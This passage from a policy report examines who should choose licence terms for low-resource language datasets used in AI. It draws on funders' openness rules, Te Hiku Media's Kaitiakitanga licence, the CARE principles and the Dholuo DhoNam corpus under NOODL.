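Small providers could also bargain together. Jia and colleagues propose groups formed around a particular task. A trial on a sample of each dataset shows which combination improves a model most, and the members then negotiate as one seller. This would help against concentrated buyers, since OpenAI alone made 24 of the 73 deals Jia and colleagues found. For a low-resource language, it would also save a developer from contacting ten providers separately. The group could hold its price only while no one released a good free alternative, and funders keep paying for free datasets. Speakers of isiXhosa may well have gained more from Swivuriso's free release than they would have from a smaller corpus sold at a high price.

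## Who has the authority to choose the terms

The provider usually chooses a dataset's licence because it owns the compilation and often the recordings, but it is rarely the only party with a claim to decide. Okorie and Omino write that the power to grant a licence can come from law, custom or usage. An elder's customary right to decide who may repeat a story might therefore count as such a power, but a court in California would be unlikely to enforce it without a supporting contract or statute.

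| Who might choose | Basis of the claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Their labour and their contracts | They seldom own any part of the dataset |
| Dataset provider | Copyright | It may not represent the speakers |
| Funder | The grant agreement | It is often far from the language |
| Speakers of the language | Custom, and consent to the use of their own voices | They seldom have a body that can decide for all of them |
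| State | Legislation and public archives | It may favour some languages over others |

Annotators have the weakest legal position of the five, but they can organise. Kenya has a Data Labelers Association, whose president, Joan Kinyua, told the AI Now Institute that talk of "human capital" hides the data workers whose labour built AI. An association could negotiate a say in the release terms, which a student hired for a few weeks of labelling could hardly do alone. Annotators of low-resource languages usually speak the language, so they could also claim a say as speakers.

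### Language communities and data communities

At the June 2025 panel that Digital Watch summarised, Melissa Omino distinguished two groups that people often lump together as "the community": the language community, which speaks a language and keeps it alive, and the data community of African developers who compile the language into datasets. She wants the language community to say what it should get in return for the use of its language. She also distinguished consent from ownership, since a farmer can agree to a recording without having any say in who uses it afterwards.

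NOODL does not put this into legal form. In a talk four months earlier, Omino described large companies negotiating with the developers who collected the data, and the community then benefiting from the deal. Tarkowski notes that the licence's creators envision a community process for deciding on benefits, but the text does not require one, and the provider names the benefit. The language community therefore has to trust the data community, which holds the legal power.

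That trust may be misplaced even when both groups live in the same country. Deshni Govender, a South African specialist in law and technology, told the panel that extraction often happens within countries and within Africa, in the name of open collaboration. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of Masakhane, GhanaNLP and the Kenyan project KenCorpus found that the communities around African language data have distinct and often conflicting interests.

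*Mafoko* (2025), a collection of terminology in South African languages, is an example of a data community choosing its own licence. The research team says it made the decision itself, adopting NOODL to protect local agency and return value to the originators. Mafoko came out four months before DhoNam, the Dholuo speech corpus that Tarkowski describes as the licence's first use.

### What funders require

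Omino says many grant agreements require CC0, though she declined to name the funders. Okorie makes the same complaint in Tarkowski's report. The published rules of three programmes for African languages are somewhat looser.

The Lacuna Fund is a joint venture of the Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and Canada's International Development Research Centre, and the German agency GIZ supported its call for underserved languages. Under the fund's *Intellectual Property Policy* (2020), grantees own their datasets but must give priority to permissive licences, and the policy names CC BY 4.0 for data. The amended *Intellectual Property Policy* (2023) added CC BY-SA. Its stated aim is to "maximize the potential for responsible release and downstream use". Advisory panels may allow stricter terms case by case to protect privacy, prevent harm or otherwise serve that aim. Benefit sharing is not a listed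 reason, so a group that wanted to use the NOODL licence would have to argue that it makes the release more responsible.

The Masakhane African Languages Hub gives grants for African language technology. In a call that closed in January 2026, it required applicants to make all data, models and code freely available to the public, according to Prime Progress' *African languages study grants now open*. ITWeb Africa's *Masakhane initiative to tackle Africa's digital language gap* reports that the money came from Google.org, the Gates Foundation, the British foreign ministry and the Canadian centre. The Hub then joined Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org in a second programme, LINGUA Africa. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* offered up to $50,000 in cash and up to $50,000 in computing credits for building a dataset, and all funded projects are "expected to contribute openly licensed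 resources".

None of these rules names CC0. The strict mandates that Omino describes are probably in individual grant agreements or in other funders' rules. Creative Commons helped make CC BY and CC0 the usual requirement by working with major research funders to harmonise their rules. It now asks what disadvantages that harmonisation has, and whether it should also support licences that communities write themselves.

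The funders give practical reasons for wanting data to be open. Microsoft and its partners want others to be able to reuse the data in research, open models and working applications, so that African languages are not an afterthought in AI. The Masakhane Hub wants later researchers to build on what it pays for. The Lacuna Fund argued in its call for proposals that open data stays useful when a whole community has invested in it. Openness can also save money, though none of the funders gives this as a reason. If a grantee keeps a dataset private and then loses interest, the next funder has to pay for the same recordings again.

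Okorie thinks that funders should prescribe less and leave the people who make a dataset freer to choose its terms, because control over money gives funders enormous power over those terms. She does not object to openness as such. Competition for funding supports her point about power. The Masakhane African Languages Hub's third funding round, which included LINGUA Africa, drew more than 800 applications, according to the Hub's *Announcement successful applicants*. An applicant facing that competition can legally refuse the openness condition but is unlikely to try to bargain over it.

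Still, a funder that pays for a public resource can reasonably insist that the public gets it. The fairest compromise is probably to make an open licence the default and publish a list of accepted reasons for departing from it, which the Lacuna Fund already partly allows. A request from the speakers would need to be one of those reasons.

Funders can also change their minds about licence terms. GIZ published *Creating community-driven datasets* (Krewer, 2023), which draws lessons from Common Voice's open collections in East Africa. Two years later, GIZ was paying for a pilot in Kenya to find an alternative to CC0.

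### Te Hiku Media and the CARE principles

Te Hiku Media is a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five local tribes. In 2018 it collected more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days by running a competition in which about 2,500 people read sentences aloud. People took part because they knew the station, which had broadcast in Māori for decades, and because groups could win prizes.

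Lionbridge, an American company, offered to pay the station Te Hiku by the hour for recordings, and the station declined. In *IKTRACE*, Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) describe the refusal of corporate offers as an example of Indigenous control over data. Te Hiku wrote its own terms, the Kaitiakitanga licence. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship: Te Hiku looks after the recordings on behalf of the people they came from and does not own them in the ordinary sense. Anyone who wants the data must ask, respect Māori values and pass benefits back to Māori. Tarkowski quotes the licence's reason for rejecting open release: with it, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

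Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own Māori speech recognition, which it later reported to be about 92% accurate. It also won government funding for Papa Reo, a platform that offers language tools to others while Te Hiku keeps the recordings. A guardian can therefore keep data closed and still give speakers technology, though Te Hiku needed public money and engineers that most small providers lack.

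A guardian can set terms only for its own recordings, so Te Hiku could refuse to sell its audio but had no control over anyone else's. When OpenAI released Whisper in 2022, the model's training data included 1,381 hours of audio that OpenAI had collected from the internet and identified as Māori.

The CARE principles turn the same idea into a general standard. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published them in 2019. The letters stand for:

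- **Collective benefit.** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control.** They should govern how others collect, hold and use it.
- **Responsibility.** Those who work with the data should show how it supports the people it came from.
- **Ethics.** Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

The CARE principles address who should control data, whereas earlier standards dealt mainly with whether people could find and reuse it. First Nations in Canada already had a stricter set of principles called OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. Neither set is a licence, and a company is bound by them only if a law, a contract or a funder's rule says so. They can still support demands like one from the Algonquian Dictionaries Project in Canada, which forbids unauthorised data mining and once called on AI repositories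 to delete data that someone had extracted improperly.

"Authority to control" works best where an organisation exists to exercise it. Azin and colleagues built a taxonomy of Inuit knowledge with the Kitikmeot Heritage Society, with which their research group had worked for over a decade, and obtained a research licence from the Nunavut Research Institute. The Inuit partners asked for control over how others present their language, including credit for an Elder who coins a new Inuinnaqtun word. Researchers in Nunavut know whom to ask, but most African languages with millions of speakers have no comparable body, and many of those speakers do not regard themselves as Indigenous in the sense CARE assumes.

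### The Dholuo workshops

The DhoNam speech corpus is the best-known attempt to let an African language community choose its own licence terms. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice* page, some communities had questioned CC0 because foreign companies could use open data in ways that did not serve those communities. In 2025 Mozilla therefore supported a pilot of a community-centred licence, with money from the German development ministry provided through GIZ. The pilot involved speakers of Dholuo, a language of western Kenya and northern Tanzania.

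According to Maseno University's *Common Voice* report on the workshop, members of the Dholuo community met linguists, lawyers and AI researchers to "discuss and co-create a community license". Lilian Wanzare, a computational linguist at Maseno, led the project and Omino facilitated. The group ended up adopting NOODL.

Accounts differ on who chose the licence. Tarkowski writes that the people who made the dataset chose it in workshops. According to the dataset's Mozilla Data Collective page, "community representatives" helped determine it, with support from Omino's centre, CIPIT, and from the Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence. On its project page, CIPIT mentions a cohort of Dholuo data collectors and calls the Maseno Centre itself the first NOODL community. These could all be the same people, but nobody seems to have published how many took part, which licences they compared,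 or whether they voted.

The set-up also favoured a new licence. The pilot existed to try an alternative to CC0, the university's report opens with the case against CC0, and the facilitator had co-written NOODL. The participants may well have preferred a new licence anyway. Omino reports that Dholuo speakers wanted something lasting that the whole community could use, and that royalties did not meet that wish. In a more convincing test, someone with no stake in the choice would present CC BY, a non-commercial licence and NOODL side by side, with the drawbacks of each.

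Before the recordings in October and November 2025, the project's organisers rightly told each speaker what the data was for and which licence would apply. Anyone who disliked NOODL could decline to take part. Contributors can also decline under a grant agreement that fixes CC0, but they have no part in choosing the terms.

Community participation does not always lead to restrictive licences. *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026) describes a Peruvian project with a local university and a community group, Illariy Ch'aska. Volunteers recorded about 70 hours of speech and received certificates and vouchers, and the data is under CC0. The organisers settled the licence during preparation, when Common Voice was also being adapted to Puno Quechua. Common Voice offered communities only CC0, so choosing the platform had already determined the terms. The project is therefore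 weak evidence that Quechua speakers prefer CC0, just as the Dholuo case is weak evidence that Dholuo speakers prefer NOODL.

Community authority is easier to show for a small language. *Vavanagi* (2026) presents a platform for Hula, a language with about 10,000 speakers in Papua New Guinea. The Hula community started and designed the platform, and it governs the data. The paper also places projects on a spectrum from consultation to community governance. DhoNam falls somewhere in the middle, since the speakers had a say but Mozilla set the question and a university holds the data.

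### Consent to an irrevocable licence

Most open licences are irrevocable, and NOODL is irrevocable for users in developing countries. Wanzare told the June 2025 panel that informed consent is a continuous process, in which contributors follow what happens to their data. CIPIT reports a similar call for "dynamic consent" at an event on open African data. Dynamic consent would let contributors update their permissions as uses change. Both ideas are hard to combine with an irrevocable licence.

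Suppose a student labels political posts and learns three years later that a ministry is using them to find critics. She cannot revoke the licence, because the provider granted it. The provider can stop distributing the files, leave her labels out of the next version and write to the users it knows about. Users who already have a copy under CC BY may keep using it. A speaker who had contributed recordings would have more legal protection, since data-protection law gives people rights over recordings of their own voices.

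Before release, the provider can explain to contributors in plain words that nobody can undo the licence, and give them a few weeks between the end of the work and publication to withdraw. It can also grant access for a fixed period and ask contributors again before renewing it, which is the closest option to dynamic consent. This would work only with controlled access, and it would not affect models that users had already trained. Most developers would probably avoid a dataset whose permission might lapse halfway through a project.

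A community's approval also doesn't mean that each member consents. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026), a framework for collecting speech with queer communities, makes personal autonomy one of its four phases, alongside the community, the formulation of the project and the ways of taking part. A group may want a dataset while one member fears that relatives will recognise their voice. That member should be able to refuse without having to persuade the group.

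### Disagreement, borders and diaspora

Dholuo speakers already disagree in practice. Some have recorded for Common Voice under CC0 and others for DhoNam under NOODL. Google's WAXAL collection also includes Dholuo, under an open licence. Each speaker could join the project whose terms they preferred, so no group had to outvote another. This is a good way to handle disagreement over new recordings, but openly licensed recordings weaken the bargaining position of speakers who want conditions, even if those speakers are the majority.

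Choosing terms for old recordings is harder. A radio archive cannot be recorded again, many of the people on the tapes have died, and their families may want different things, so somebody has to choose for all of them. An archive can set terms for each recording separately, as endangered-language archives do, and follow the strictest wish among the people connected with it. That would close some tapes that most listeners would gladly share.

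Dholuo is spoken in both Kenya and Tanzania, but according to DhoNam's data page, its licence covers adult speakers from the Kenyan Dholuo community. Tanzanian speakers had no documented part in choosing the licence, yet a Tanzanian start-up using the data would have to follow it. This seems acceptable as long as the terms apply only to recordings made in Kenya and Tanzanians remain free to make recordings of their own. If Kenya claimed authority over Dholuo itself, Tanzania could make the same claim, and a developer would not know whose terms to follow.

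Members of a diaspora may care deeply about a language but live far from the people who use it every day. Online voting would favour emigrants with good internet connections, while a meeting in Kisumu would exclude them. One option is to let everyone who contributed to the dataset vote on its terms, wherever they live, and to consult others, whether abroad or in the next village, without giving them a vote or a veto.

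Claims to speak for millions of people deserve the most suspicion. Between 4.2 and 5 million people speak Dholuo, so the 59 speakers in DhoNam are about one in 70,000 to 85,000. Nearly half were in their late teens or twenties, and none was over 60, although many communities would expect elders to speak for the language. The sample is reasonable for a speech corpus but is weak evidence of what Dholuo speakers want. The Maseno Centre can fairly say that it asked its contributors. It could also publish who attended the workshops, what they compared and what they disagreed about, which would take little effort and let other speakers judge the claim.

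### States and digital public goods

Governments can override all the other candidates. A copyright exception lets companies train on a dataset regardless of its licence, and the Indian committee's 2025 proposal would replace the provider's choice with a right to royalties. Govender suggested following the model of the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty that lets countries require consent and a share of the benefits before foreigners use their plants or other genetic resources. A similar treaty for language would give small providers a state to enforce their terms, which a licence cannot do. It would also let a ministry decide the terms, and speakers of a minority language may trust a ministry less than they trust a foreign company.

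India has built the most infrastructure for sharing language data, and it does not require a single level of openness. Its Bhashini programme, launched in 2022, funds language technology and invites citizens to donate speech and translations. In March 2025 the government opened AIKosh, a national platform for datasets and models, where providers can require permission for access. Publicly funded datasets have often been released openly, such as IndicVoices, a speech collection in 22 languages under CC BY 4.0.

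The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024 that calls for more African datasets, including in African languages, and leaves licensing to its members. Ghana's draft AI strategy gives data collectors guidelines on collecting, storing and sharing data, according to a GIZ adviser on the June 2025 panel. Kenya held a validation workshop for its National Data Governance Policy on 5 February 2026. Yusuf (2026), in *Sovereign Data, Empowered Citizens*, describes the policy as treating data as a strategic national asset. The policy covers data in general and mainly addresses the problem of ministries keeping separate records that they cannot combine. If officials later apply the same idea to speech corpora, "national asset" could mean free access for Kenyan developers or state control over what the Maseno Centre may release.

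The digital public goods movement has the clearest rule on openness. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies open software, data and content that help with the United Nations' development goals as digital public goods. Datasets need a recognised open licence. CC0 and CC BY qualify, and Common Voice counts as a digital public good. NOODL almost certainly does not qualify, because it sets different terms for different users. A provider that wants the label therefore has to give up the conditions that Okorie and Omino think fairness requires.

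The digital public goods movement is reconsidering its rules for AI. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, recommends supporting training data in local languages as public-good infrastructure. No AI system had met the movement's standard at the time of writing. In a foreword, officials of the Asian Development Bank, which paid for the study, warn that requiring full openness of training data and model weights could invite misuse and undermine the public interest. The report also proposes a separate pathway for "public-interest data stewardship". If the Digital Public Goods Alliance adopts one, a provider with controlled access might qualify, and governments that look for the digital public good label when choosing what to fund would have less reason to insist on CC BY.
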